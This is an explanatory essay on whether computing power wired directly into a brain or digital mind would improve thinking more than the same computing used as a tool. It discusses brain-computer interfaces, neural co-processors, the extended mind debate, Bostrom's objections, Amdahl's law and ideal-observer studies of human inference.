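# Could Computing Power Attached Directly to a Mind Improve Its Cognition?

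## What would it mean to attach computing power directly to a mind?

A person who wants the product of 47 and 86 can type the numbers into a calculator and read 4,042 off the display. Suppose instead that the person thinks of 47 times 86 and 4,042 comes to mind, just as 4 does when they think of 2 + 2. The same chip might do the multiplication in both cases, and only the route between the chip and the rest of the person's thinking would differ.

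Computing power is how many operations on information a system can perform per second and how much information it can hold in memory as it does so. Tool use means using an added computer through the ordinary senses and movements, as with a screen and keyboard. Direct integration means that the added computer exchanges signals with a mind's internal processes without going through the eyes or hands. Engineers have built simple forms of direct integration for people with deafness, paralysis and epilepsy, but not yet an implant that does multiplication for its user.

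Computing power attached directly to a mind would have to improve on ordinary tool use, which is already fast. Players of the video game Tetris must fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can rotate a shape either in imagination or with a button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers cited these figures and imagined a player whose neural implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. On Kirsh and Maglio's numbers, the implant could save at most the 200 milliseconds spent selecting the button, and probably less, since the player must still decide whether to use it. So a case for direct integration can't rest on the speed of computers, because tool users already benefit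 from it.

Much depends on where in the mind the computing attaches. In perception, where systems such as vision turn raw signals into perceived features, added computing could supply features that the natural system lacks. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, an openly speculative essay, the blogger tsvibt notes that vision assigns roughly three values (the dimensions of colour) to each point of a flat field, and wonders whether the visual cortex could learn to handle more. For concepts, the categories in which a person recognises and remembers things, tsvibt suggests feeding in the internal activity of a capable artificial neural network, which would look like static on a screen but might become usable if it went straight to neurons. In deliberate reasoning, a person would call for a step, such as inverting a matrix, and get the result without working through it.

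### Neurons, spikes and electrodes

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, according to *iHuman* (2019), the Royal Society's survey of the field. Each neuron can connect to thousands of others through synapses. A neuron signals by firing, which means producing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, that makes the neurons that receive it more or less likely to fire. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of perception, planning and voluntary movement.

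An electrode can pick up this electrical activity, or deliver current that makes nearby neurons fire. In *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) note that electrodes on the scalp may locate activity only to within a few centimetres, while fine electrodes inside the cortex can detect the spikes of a single neuron. Electrodes on the brain's surface have intermediate precision and record from roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons. Each separately recorded or stimulated site is a channel, and the number of channels limits how much an implant can exchange with the brain.

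More channels would not by themselves let an engineer send a number such as 4,042 to someone's cortex, because nobody knows which pattern of neural activity would represent it. The Royal Society lists the "neural code", the language in which neurons communicate, among the things science has yet to work out. Either researchers must work out this code or the brain must learn to interpret the device's signals. The second option relies on plasticity, the capacity of a nervous system to change its connections and responses with experience.

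Under Hebb's rule, the best-known rule of plasticity, if one group of neurons consistently fires just before another, the connections from the first to the second grow stronger. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes an experiment by Jackson, Mavoori and Fetz in freely moving primates, in which a device detected spikes at one site in the motor cortex and stimulated a second site a few milliseconds later. After two days, this timed stimulation had changed the brain's wiring, and the movements that the first site produced had shifted to resemble those of the second.

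### Which way the signals run

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records signals from a brain, delivers signals to it, or does both. BNCI Horizon 2020, a European research project, used the term more narrowly, telling the public that BCIs "do not write to the brain", but the definition that Jain and colleagues quote allows for stimulation that creates useful inputs. The broader sense is the relevant one for added computing, and tsvibt divides such interfaces by the direction of their signals.

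A brain-to-computer interface reads neural activity and turns it into commands, for instance to move a cursor. A computer-to-brain interface sends signals from a computer to the brain. The most familiar example is the cochlear implant, in which a microphone picks up sound, a processor converts it to electrical signals, and electrodes pass these to the auditory nerve. A brain-to-computer-to-brain interface reads neural activity, computes something from it and stimulates the brain in response, which is called a closed loop.

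Only the two kinds that deliver signals to the brain can add computing to thought itself. A purely brain-to-computer device gives a person another way to enter input, as a keyboard does. The computer's answer still has to come back through the eyes or ears, so this remains tool use, perhaps very good tool use. tsvibt mostly sees no way for outputs from the brain alone to raise intelligence greatly, but thinks someone who could adjust dozens of parameters of a computation by thought, while watching the display change, might manage kinds of thinking that are too laborious by hand.

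A computer-to-brain device sends its results directly into the brain, but it has no access to what its owner is thinking. This hardly matters for perception, where the input comes from the world, but it is a serious limitation for reasoning. To help with reasoning, a device has to read from the brain as well as write to it. An implant can't multiply 47 by 86 and return 4,042, for example, until it has received both numbers.

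Most existing loops do only simple computation. In work by Flesher and colleagues that Rao describes, a paralysed patient controlled a robotic hand through electrodes in the motor cortex, while sensors in the hand's finger motors set the strength of stimulation in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The computer only translated signals between brain and hand. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a recent review, distinguishes this artificial sensory feedback from a second design, in which the device converts recorded brain signals into stimulation of the same or another brain region. The second design is closer to the imaginary calculator.

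Rao proposes a "neural co-processor", an artificial neural network that takes in activity from one set of brain areas and produces patterns of stimulation for another. Training it is difficult because nobody knows what the correct stimulation is, so nobody can supply examples. Rao therefore adds a second network, the emulator, which learns from many trials what behaviour each pattern of stimulation produces. Suppose a patient tries to reach a target and the hand lands to the left of it. The training procedure passes that error backwards through the emulator and into the co-processor, changing only the co-processor's weights. The next pattern of stimulation should then bring the hand closer. The brain adapts at the same time.

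The same procedure could in principle train an implant to multiply, with wrong answers as the errors instead of missed targets, but the evidence is thin. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) tested the idea in computer simulations of lost function, as groundwork for trials in living brains. *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* ran an artificial network in a closed loop with the brains of non-human primates, though its aim was rehabilitation.

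A loop that added something to a healthy brain might look like tsvibt's "prediction assist". A device would read a stream of neural activity, and a very large machine learning model would predict that activity a tenth of a second, half a second, one second and five seconds ahead. The device would then feed the predictions back into the brain. The brain would have to find a use for them, and no one has shown that it could.

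### Part of the mind, or merely connected to it?

If such a loop worked and the product came to mind, would the person have done the multiplication, or only received the result from a chip? Philosophers have argued over a version of this question for decades, mostly using examples with simpler technology.

Clark and Chalmers illustrate the extended mind thesis with two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as a stored memory guides hers. The thesis rests on the parity principle, under which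 something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that everyone would call cognitive inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get information from it, and trusts that information automatically. Not every notebook meets these conditions. They consider also requiring that he consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, but leave that open. They also think that if people could plug a module for short-term memory or geometric reasoning into their brains, its processing would be as cognitive as if it had always been there.

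In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. They illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Motor neurons, similarly, are coupled to muscles but are not parts of them. Adams and Aizawa argue that to count as cognitive, a process must work the way cognition works and must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of the digits on a display, does not depend on social convention. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

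A chip that multiplies exactly as a pocket calculator does would seem to fail their test just as badly if it were wired into the cortex, because their objection has little to do with whether the device is inside the skull.

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, published in the same volume as Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark replies that no single neuron thinks either, and that it would be equally silly to ask why one cell in a monkey's visual cortex thought it saw a spiral. Coupling is supposed to settle whether a part belongs to a larger thinking system, and the part itself need not think. Clark adds that even if Adams and Aizawa found their mark of the cognitive, something like coupling would still have to decide whose mind a suitable part belonged to. His reply answers the objection about the pencil, but it is a weaker answer to the demand for a theory, since Clark and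 Chalmers drew their conditions largely from intuitions about how people ordinarily talk of belief. Piredda (2017) defends the thesis against both charges in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, and the dispute continues.

Whether added computing helps does not depend on whether the device counts as part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Inga has a fast link to her memory while Otto has a slow one to his notebook. They reply with the example of Lucy, whose biological memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her mind. Her thinking might be less efficient, they say, but she still has her beliefs. They may well be right about belief, but someone considering an implant wants to know about efficiency. Even if Otto's notebook were part of his mind, he would still have to spend time finding the right page.

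It is therefore enough to test whether direct attachment changes performance in a way that tool use does not match. A fair comparison would keep the computing the same and change only how it reaches the mind. The experiment with Flesher's patient comes close, since success at grasping with the right force was significantly higher with stimulation than with vision alone. But vision alone gave the patient less information about force. A better control would have shown the sensor readings as a bar on a screen, so that the patient could get the same information by sight.

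### What would count as an improvement

Adding a machine's computing power to the brain's is a poor measure of augmentation, because it would count anyone sitting at a large enough computer as exceptionally intelligent. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses this measure in a formal model without experiments, and sets no upper limit on the total. Kitamura also assumes that the flow of information between brain and machine can't exceed the brain's own capacity, but applies this limit only to decisions that require the person's genuine consent. The limit would seem to apply to every other use that passes through the brain as well.

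Performance is the better measure, and any gain should first be judged against the starting level. Restoration brings back a lost ability, while enhancement raises performance above the healthy level. Cochlear implants had given or restored hearing to more than 400,000 people by 2019, yet the Royal Society judged that even the most advanced could not recreate the richness of the signals from a healthy ear. Their success at restoration shows that a brain can use a computed signal, but not that a healthy brain would gain from one.

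An improvement should also appear on tasks that the person and the device did not train on. Anyone who practises a memory game for a month gets better at it, and an implant tuned to that game may help with nothing else. And the gain should be net of losses. *iHuman* describes a trial in which ten US Air Force personnel received weak electrical stimulation through the scalp while juggling four tasks on one screen, and did about 30% better than colleagues who received none. The participants were at work on an air base, so this looks like enhancement. But the Royal Society also passes on a warning from other scientists that such stimulation may improve one ability and damage another, and a score on the four tasks can't reveal that. (Nor did the headset add any computing.)

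All of this concerns biological brains, in which every signal has to cross living tissue. An upload, a hypothetical human mind run as software on a computer, would need no surgery. An engineer could connect a new module to any simulated neuron, though a mind with a human design might not be able to use the connection. Designers of an artificial mind can avoid that problem by building in the extra computing from the start and training everything else around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kaj Sotala, two writers on artificial intelligence, were thinking mainly of digital minds when they argued for the benefits of built-in computing. Results from one case do not automatically apply to another, because an implant may disappoint due to poor electrodes, and an artificial system may succeed because of training that no adult brain could undergo.

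## Why might built-in computing do more than the same computing used as a tool?

People can see that a cup is about to fall off a table without working it out, but to learn whether a program will crash, a programmer has to read it line by line or run it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) attributes this difference to a missing modality, since people have no perceptual system for code as they have vision for objects. They rely instead on abstract reasoning and on compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Yudkowsky thinks the fragility of software shows how awkward this is, and suggests that a mind that could perceive code might program better than people do even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

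His reason is that perception and deliberate reasoning are good at different things. People can reason about almost anything, including how vision works, but nobody can reason fast enough to do what vision does in real time. When none of the senses people happen to have can handle a problem, they must reason through it slowly.

### What it would take to perceive code

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares a "codic cortex", Yudkowsky's name for a modality for code, to colour vision. A blue object looks blue under both a yellow lamp and a red one, even though the light reaching the eye is very different. Vision partly involves finding invariants, the features that stay the same while the raw signal changes. A codic cortex would have to find the invariants of programs.

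Sotala's example is the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-ninth and twenty-eighth, and those calls make further calls until they reach the start of the sequence. An iterative program keeps the last two numbers, adds them, and repeats. The programs look quite different but produce the same numbers, and a mind with a codic cortex would perceive them as the same piece of code.

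The two programs give the same results, but they do very different amounts of work. In its simplest form, the recursive program makes more than a million calls to compute the thirtieth Fibonacci number, because it repeatedly recalculates earlier numbers. The iterative program needs about thirty additions. A programmer who cares about speed would want the two to look different.

*Sensory modality for code*, a blog post prompted by Yudkowsky's paper, tries to work out the steps. It starts from a simpler case, a program that watches robot football through a camera above the field. The program has to pick out unusual pixels, group pixels of one colour into shapes, assemble the shapes into robots, convert positions in the picture to positions on the field, and match each robot to its previous position. It discards nearly everything else in the image, such as the texture of the robots. The author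 describes this process as translation into the language the rest of the system thinks in, and adds that a camera feed is not yet a modality if nothing else in the system can use it.

For code, the same approach would replace a group of instructions with a black box labeled with what the group does, then replace groups of boxes with larger boxes. The author could not work out how to produce the labels. A label has to describe what the code does without describing how, ideally well enough that someone could rewrite the program from the labels alone. Computability theory rules out a perfect solution, since no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. Vision has no perfect procedure either, and relies on assumptions that hold for ordinary scenes but fail for optical illusions. A codic cortex might handle ordinary programs in the same way.

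### Search trees, spare capacity and new hardware

Yudkowsky also expects gains at the border between automatic and deliberate thinking. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, connecting his brain to a computer and writing search trees that feed his intuitive perception of the board. A search tree follows each possible move, each possible reply, and so on. With about 30 legal moves at every turn, two moves by each player produce about 810,000 lines of play. If Kasparov used a chess program as a tool, he would have to enter a position, read a score or recommended move, and start again for his next idea. In Yudkowsky's version, a square would simply look dangerous to him, as squares already do after decades of practice, but the impression would be based on the computer's search.

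Chess is an awkward example of the value of built-in search, because programs now play far better than any person. Someone who wants to win would do better to copy a program's moves than to use an implant. Built-in search could help only in work where the person contributes something the program lacks. Yudkowsky thinks the method used by Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, doesn't generalise outside chess, so he presumably has wider kinds of thinking in mind.

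Brains are also bad at moving processing power between subsystems in real time. Someone doing a sum with their eyes shut can't use their whole visual cortex for arithmetic for ten seconds and then switch it back, whereas a computer reassigns its processors all the time. A chip can also imitate many slow units by taking them in turn, because it performs billions of steps a second in sequence, while Yudkowsky puts the limit for neurons at about 200 spikes a second. Slow neurons can't combine to imitate one fast unit. A digital mind might therefore run simple, routine trains of thought very quickly, although by Amdahl's law the slow parts of a task would still take as long as before.

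An AI's computing power can also grow. A human brain has a fixed upper limit on its computing power and loses neurons with age, but an AI project that gets more funding can rent more machines, perhaps hundreds of times as many. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold relative to other primates over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. When computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. He grants that intelligence is more software than hardware. That caveat matters because natural selection had five million years to find uses for the extra tissue, while a project that rents more machines still has to find uses for them.

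Yudkowsky also warns that the strengths of ordinary programs may not carry over to a mind that runs on a computer, any more than the traits of amoebas carry over to people. A mind built on a chip that multiplies perfectly might still be poor at multiplication, unless something connects the chip's arithmetic to the mind's thinking.

### Modules, and perceiving the weather

Sotala treats a new modality as a special case of a new mental module, a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Psychologists have proposed that people have modules for recognising faces, for number and for language, among others. Specialisation helps because a module can be efficient by exploiting the regularities of its problem. Many computational problems are intractable in general but easy in special cases with convenient properties. Sotala concludes that a mind able to design its own modules might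 eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even with no advantage in hardware. If that is right, the benefit of added computing depends more on the software it runs than on the amount of computing added.

He gave a more vivid example in paragraphs he cut before publication. Meteorologists have detailed simulations of the weather, but they can study only a small portion of a simulation at a time, which makes subtle errors hard to spot. To understand the simulation, they rebuild a partial copy in their heads. If it connected directly to the mind, he suggested, a person might take in all its relevant details as quickly as those of a picture. In the same paragraphs, he described a patient with neglect, a condition in which people lose awareness of part of their visual field. She knew what a mirror was, but when a mirror showed her a pen on her neglected side, she said the pen was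 behind the mirror and tried to reach through the glass. Her general reasoning was intact, but it did not make up for the missing perception.

The case supports the idea that reasoning can't easily replace a specialised system. It doesn't show that an adult could acquire a new one, because the patient had lost a system that had developed as she grew up.

Sotala mentions one way a living person might acquire artificial modules, the "exocortices" he proposed with Harri Valpola. These implants would connect to the brain and gradually take over functions of the cortex. Sotala and Valpola saw them as a feasible extension of existing research on prostheses for the hippocampus, which is needed for forming memories, and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. An exocortex that only took over existing functions would not make its owner smarter, but those functions would then run on hardware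 that engineers could expand.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for direct integration comes to this:

1. For some problems, a specialised system such as vision is far faster than step-by-step reasoning.
2. Brains have no specialised system for many problems that people now work on, such as understanding software or checking a weather model.
3. A computer could run such a system.
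4. When the computer is a tool, its results have to pass through the senses, and the person has to ask for them and attend to them. Only a small part of what the computer finds ever enters the person's thinking.
5. If the computer exchanged signals with the mind's internal processes, much more could enter.
6. The mind could learn to use what entered.
7. The gain would be larger than the costs.

So the same computing would improve thinking more if it were built in than if it were a tool.

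Most people would agree that vision is faster than reasoning and that brains have no sense for software. They disagree mostly about how much the senses limit cognition, and whether a brain could use signals that bypassed them.

### Is the screen really the problem?

tsvibt imagines a display with thousands of little squares, each showing one value. The viewer has to keep finding and looking at whichever squares matter at that moment. Because the eyes move, a given square also lands on a different part of the visual field each time, so the visual cortex has to learn to follow the useful signal around and route it to wherever the brain needs it. A channel that runs into the brain always stimulates the same few neurons, and the rest of the brain can learn once and for all what those neurons mean.

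His other reason concerns data with no spatial layout, such as the internal activity of an artificial neural network. The early stages of vision may be hard-wired for visual computations, so he suspects that such data would be better sent directly to a deeper area. A display can reach that area only through the early stages.

tsvibt doesn't think this justifies every implant. A compass reading or an infrared overlay could go straight to the brain and would work with the eyes shut, but in his view the advantage over special glasses comes nowhere near the cost of brain surgery. Feeding in words one by one would be much like listening to an audiobook. He is a little more interested in feeding in a whole paragraph at once. Only the fovea, a small central part of the retina, sees sharply enough for reading, and the brain has to process a detailed image to recover the few bits of information in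 a word. Even so, he admits, a paragraph that arrived all at once might feel like one the person had memorised, and they would still have to go through it in order to get anything out of it.

Suppose a forecaster is checking a weather model with 10,000 cells, one of which contains an error. Inspecting the cells one at a time would take about 56 minutes, assuming three glances a second. If all 10,000 values reached the brain together, and the brain had learned to perceive them, the odd one might stand out like a red apple among green ones.

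A sceptic would answer that no forecaster works like this. On a 100-by-100 map with each cell coloured by its temperature, the visual cortex takes in the cells together, so a warm cell in a cold region stands out in a glance or two, without surgery. On this view, the 56 minutes are due to a bad display and aren't evidence of the limits of the eyes.

The sceptic is right about temperature, but a weather model can hold too many quantities to show on one map. If each cell has five quantities at twenty heights, that makes 100 values per cell and a million in all. Colour can show about three values per point, so the forecaster needs 34 maps. Glancing at them all takes only about 11 seconds, but the error might be a mismatch between the humidity on one map and the wind on another. Neither map looks wrong by itself, so the forecaster has to remember one while looking at the other. A direct feed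 might make such a mismatch easier to detect.

The sceptic can still tell the computer to mark mismatches in red, but only if someone can specify in advance what counts as a mismatch. A good deal of scientific work involves looking for patterns that a person would recognise but couldn't describe beforehand. So direct input is most likely to help when the data don't fit into pictures and the viewer doesn't yet know what to look for, which is a much narrower claim than a reader might have drawn from the 56 minutes.

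### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to produce minds far beyond the human level. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives three reasons: the health risks are substantial, the existing routes into and out of the brain are hard to compete with, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

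Bostrom lists infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline among the risks of brain implants. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient might accept such losses, but a healthy volunteer would need a very large gain to do so. Supporters reply that electrodes will get smaller and safer, and that therapeutic uses will fund the improvements. This may well happen, but lower risk alone would not give a healthy person a reason to want an implant.

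The objection that the senses already provide a good route into the brain is harder to answer. Bostrom argues that a computer outside the body could give a healthy person most of the benefits of an implant at far less risk. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is already adapted to extracting meaning from them. Defenders of direct input can reply that this capacity is for images and is of little use for data that look like static. The figure therefore supports Bostrom's argument only when someone can turn the data into a good picture, though the weather maps show that this is often possible.

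Finally, Bostrom argues that extra input would do little for thinking unless the brain could make sense of it. He holds that making sense of things uses almost the whole brain, so an implant would have to upgrade nearly all of it. Anyone who could build such an implant would already have human-level artificial intelligence, and could run it on a computer outside the body.

This seems too strong, because the added computer could do some of the interpreting. It could send the forecaster a signal for "storm forming here" instead of a million raw values, and the brain already has a concept of a storm. But a message that short would fit easily on a screen. If the device interprets less, a direct link becomes more useful, but the brain has to do more work that it has no training for. Direct integration therefore needs signals that are too numerous to display but simple enough to learn. Natural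 vision uses signals of this kind, since its early stages supply many simple features, such as edges and colours, for later stages to combine. Experiments would be needed to show whether an adult brain could do the same with features from a machine.

### Do brains and machines share a format?

Bostrom also doubts that anyone could download knowledge from one brain to another, because, as *SRG 4* summarises his argument, each brain represents concepts in its own way. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge takes nearly the opposite view in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an essay he labels speculative.

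Millidge starts from artificial networks, which represent a concept as an embedding, a long list of numbers. In large networks, many features correspond to directions, so adding a certain list of numbers to an embedding strengthens a certain feature. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion train small add-ons for particular styles and mix them in weighted sums, and the mixtures mostly behave as expected. Millidge believes brains represent the world in a similar way. If so, a fairly simple translator might connect a brain to artificial modules for new senses, languages or skills. The translator could be mostly linear, meaning that each number on one side is a weighted sum of the numbers on the other. He thinks the only fundamental bottleneck would be how much an interface can read from and write to the brain.

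The evidence from image generators is weaker than it looks. Add-ons for Stable Diffusion combine well because their makers start from the same base model, so the add-ons all use that model's numbers in the same way. A brain shares no base model with a computer or with another brain. Millidge could answer that the formats differ only by a translation, which a computer can learn from examples, and that may prove true for reading brain activity. Writing to the brain is harder because an engineer must also find stimulation that produces the right pattern of activity, and each electrode affects whatever neurons are nearby.

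One reader of the essay asked for literature to support the comparison, since biological neurons work very differently from artificial ones. Another pointed out that neurons can't form new connections fast enough for someone to download a skill in moments, so the skill would have to stay in the artificial part. The person would then have constant access to a skilled module, which could be very useful but is closer to having an expert on call than to having learned the skill.

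### What should the computer compute?

tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that programmers don't know how to write code that transforms neural signals in ways that would help a mind. This problem would remain even if the surgery were safe and the interface could carry any amount of information. A programmer can write a multiplication routine because multiplication has a definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of the step that turns a confused thought into a clear one. tsvibt therefore lists brain-computer interfaces among the weak methods and prefers to connect brain tissue with other brain tissue. He reasons that neurons already arrange themselves usefully when they connect with other neurons.

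tsvibt proposes two designs for putting a computer in the loop, both meant to work without anyone having to know the correct answers in advance. One of them, prediction assist, feeds a brain a network's forecasts of that brain's activity up to five seconds ahead. The brain's actual activity a few seconds later provides the correct answers for training the network. tsvibt thinks the effect might resemble a more powerful cerebellum, with the network taking over whatever is easy enough for it to learn.

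Training would need a lot of data. An implant with 3,000 channels that checked ten times a second whether each neuron had fired would yield 30,000 bits per second. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 largely on about 570 gigabytes of filtered text, and the implant would have to record continuously for nearly five years to collect that much data, though brain activity may be easier or harder to predict than text. Even with unlimited data, an accurate prediction of someone's brain activity could bring forward a solution they were five seconds from reaching, but it would contain no solution if they were never going to reach one.

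The other design, which tsvibt credits to Milan Cvitkovic, borrows from reservoir computing. In machine learning, a reservoir is a fixed network that applies many complex functions to its input, and only a simple final stage learns which of the results to use. Here the brain would be the final stage. Suppose signals A and B each track a different group of neurons, equaling 1 when that group fires and 0 when it doesn't, and it is useful to know whether exactly one group is firing. No weighted sum of A and B separates those cases from the rest. But if the device also returns the product AB, a neuron that can only add up its weighted inputs could detect them, because A + B − 2AB equals 1 when exactly one group fires and 0 otherwise.

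Unlike a predictor, a reservoir can produce combinations of signals that the brain would never have computed. But a device can form 499,500 products of pairs alone from 1,000 recorded signals, and each result needs a way back into the brain. Someone has to choose which few thousand to send, which again requires knowing what would help. The brain's own circuits already combine signals in complex ways, so many of the returned functions would probably add nothing.

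A commenter on the *Overview*, who had spent a few years researching such interfaces, thought tsvibt too pessimistic. Researchers have mostly put implants into areas that handle sensation and movement, because they understand those areas best and because operating on people calls for caution. They have hardly tested association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information from many sources and matter more for reasoning. The commenter proposed linking the areas people use for mathematics or imagination to a computer that simulates brain tissue, and pointed out that experimenters could try many programs with one implant.

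tsvibt replied that his doubts had never rested on the experimental record. He wanted a convincing candidate for the computation, something that would make a person much better at solving philosophical problems, and he hadn't seen one. The commenter's candidate was a very large number of simulated cortical columns, the small clusters of neurons that make up the cortex. Even if each worked only 1% as well as a real one, a computer could run enough of them to compensate. That assumes that poor columns add up to good ones, which isn't obvious. Yudkowsky remarks that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

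The commenter is right that the lack of results from association areas isn't evidence against the idea, though it doesn't support the idea either. Trying one program after another would be a sensible way to look for a useful computation if experimenters can score the results, as they can in chess or theorem proving. But engineers can use the same score to train a separate artificial system, without involving a brain and with far more trials. Nobody has a reliable score for philosophy, which is where tsvibt most wants help.

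### Where artificial minds differ

For any mind, specialised systems can beat general reasoning, and a computer can run them. Getting signals in and putting them to use is much easier for a mind that is itself software, because its engineers need no surgery and can train the rest of the mind to work with a new module. They can also add processors and move them between subsystems, as Yudkowsky describes, while a brain is limited to the neurons in its skull.

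Sotala adds that a digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test the copies over a long period, and delete the worse ones, though whether deleting them would be right is a separate question. This does much to solve the problem of what to compute, because a large enough search can find a useful modification without a theory of why it works. An upload could run the same search, although Sotala expects uploads to have more trouble understanding their own design. A patient with an implant has one brain, learns slowly, and can't go back to an earlier version if the experiment goes badly.

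The claim that most of a computer's results are lost when it is used as a tool is the only part of the argument that fits brains better than digital minds. A person gets those results through a screen, at the speed of reading. A digital mind could call an external program and have the full output in its memory within milliseconds, so for such a mind a tool is already close to being built in. Language models allow a direct comparison between built-in modules and external tools, but even a clear result would not show how much a person would gain from bypassing the screen.

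## Is thinking held back by a shortage of computing power?

Extra computing speeds up a task only if the task was waiting for computing. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about machines with many processors in 1967. If one step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes n times faster, Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole task:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a forecaster spends ten minutes on each storm warning, four waiting for a simulation and six thinking about the results, so f is 0.4. A computer 1,000 times as fast would finish the simulation in about a quarter of a second, but the six minutes of thinking would remain, so the forecaster would work only about 1.7 times as fast. If the simulation had taken nine of the ten minutes, the same computer would have made the forecaster about 9.9 times as fast. Even faster computers would hardly help,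 since an instantaneous one would make the forecaster only 1.67 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with a faster machine often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. The forecaster could keep the ten-minute routine and run a simulation 1,000 times as large in the same four minutes. The old computer would need 4,000 minutes to run that simulation, plus the six minutes of thinking, so the speed-up by Gustafson's measure is about 400 times.

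Solving a problem 1,000 times as large doesn't necessarily give an answer 1,000 times as good. In chess, looking ahead one more move for each player makes the search tree about 900 times larger, so a thousandfold increase in computing power extends the search by one move per side.

Nobody has measured f for human thinking, and it must vary enormously between tasks. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 in their head spends nearly all the time calculating, while someone deciding whether to change careers does very little that anybody could hand over to a chip. The forecaster's six minutes of thinking are presumably computation too, but a device can take over only the parts that someone knows how to program or train.

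### Getting more out of the same evidence

More computing might also make thinking more accurate, because most signals contain more information than their users get out of them, and better processing can recover some of the rest. It can't add information about the world that the signal lacks. If two different number plates would have left exactly the same smudge in a photograph, no software can determine from the smudge which one was there.

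Researchers measure this shortfall against an ideal observer, an imaginary decision-maker that makes the best possible use of the evidence. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) describes an ideal observer as knowing how each state of the world produces signals, including the noise in them. It uses the signals it receives to work out how probable each state is. It still makes mistakes when the evidence happens to be misleading, and only better evidence can prevent them.

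In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart report on a task in which people sorted ambiguous evidence into categories. Participants were right 76.9% of the time, while an ideal observer subject to the noise in human vision would have been right 87.0% of the time. Perfect processing would therefore have reduced their error rate from 23.1% to 13.0%, and more computing power could not have reduced it further.

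A person could fall short of the ideal by misperceiving the evidence, by combining it badly, or by reaching a sound conclusion and then pressing the wrong button. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a card game to distinguish these errors. Participants saw between 2 and 16 cards, about three a second, each showing a tilted striped pattern. All the cards came from one of two decks, which favoured opposite tilts but overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence for either. Participants then had to name the deck. Some sessions used three decks.

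The researchers analysed 22 people in their first experiment, 17 in the second and 18 in the third. People's choices strayed further from the ideal observer's as the number of cards grew. If they had reasoned perfectly and then chosen carelessly, their choices would have strayed by the same amount after 16 cards as after 2. Poor eyesight could explain the growth only if people had trouble telling apart tilts that differed by about 20 degrees. To check, the researchers sometimes asked only about the last card in the second experiment, and on those trials people could distinguish tilts of about 2.4 degrees.

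The remaining source was inference, the work of interpreting each card and adding it to the running total. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 89% of the variability beyond the ideal observer's to inference in the first experiment and 96% in the second. In their simulations, imperfect inference alone led to a different choice from the ideal observer's on 13% of trials in the first experiment and 16% in the second, compared with 2% or 3% for either imperfect vision or careless choosing alone.

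### Too little computing, or the wrong computation?

In the third experiment, participants saw every sequence of cards twice without being told. A consistent bias would lead them to repeat a mistake, while noisy reasoning would often lead them to change their answer. About a third of the shortfall came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, and about two-thirds was random. The random part alone wasted 29% of the information in each card in the two-deck game. Inattention or fatigue seems an unlikely cause, since the models allowed for occasional lapses and accuracy held steady throughout. But the sessions lasted an hour or less, and Drugowitsch and colleagues leave open whether weeks of practice would make people more precise.

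The calculation is tiny. For each card, an ideal observer works out how strongly the tilt favours each deck and adds the result to a total. A pocket calculator could do this for 16 cards, so a brain with 86 billion neurons is presumably short of something more specific than raw operations.

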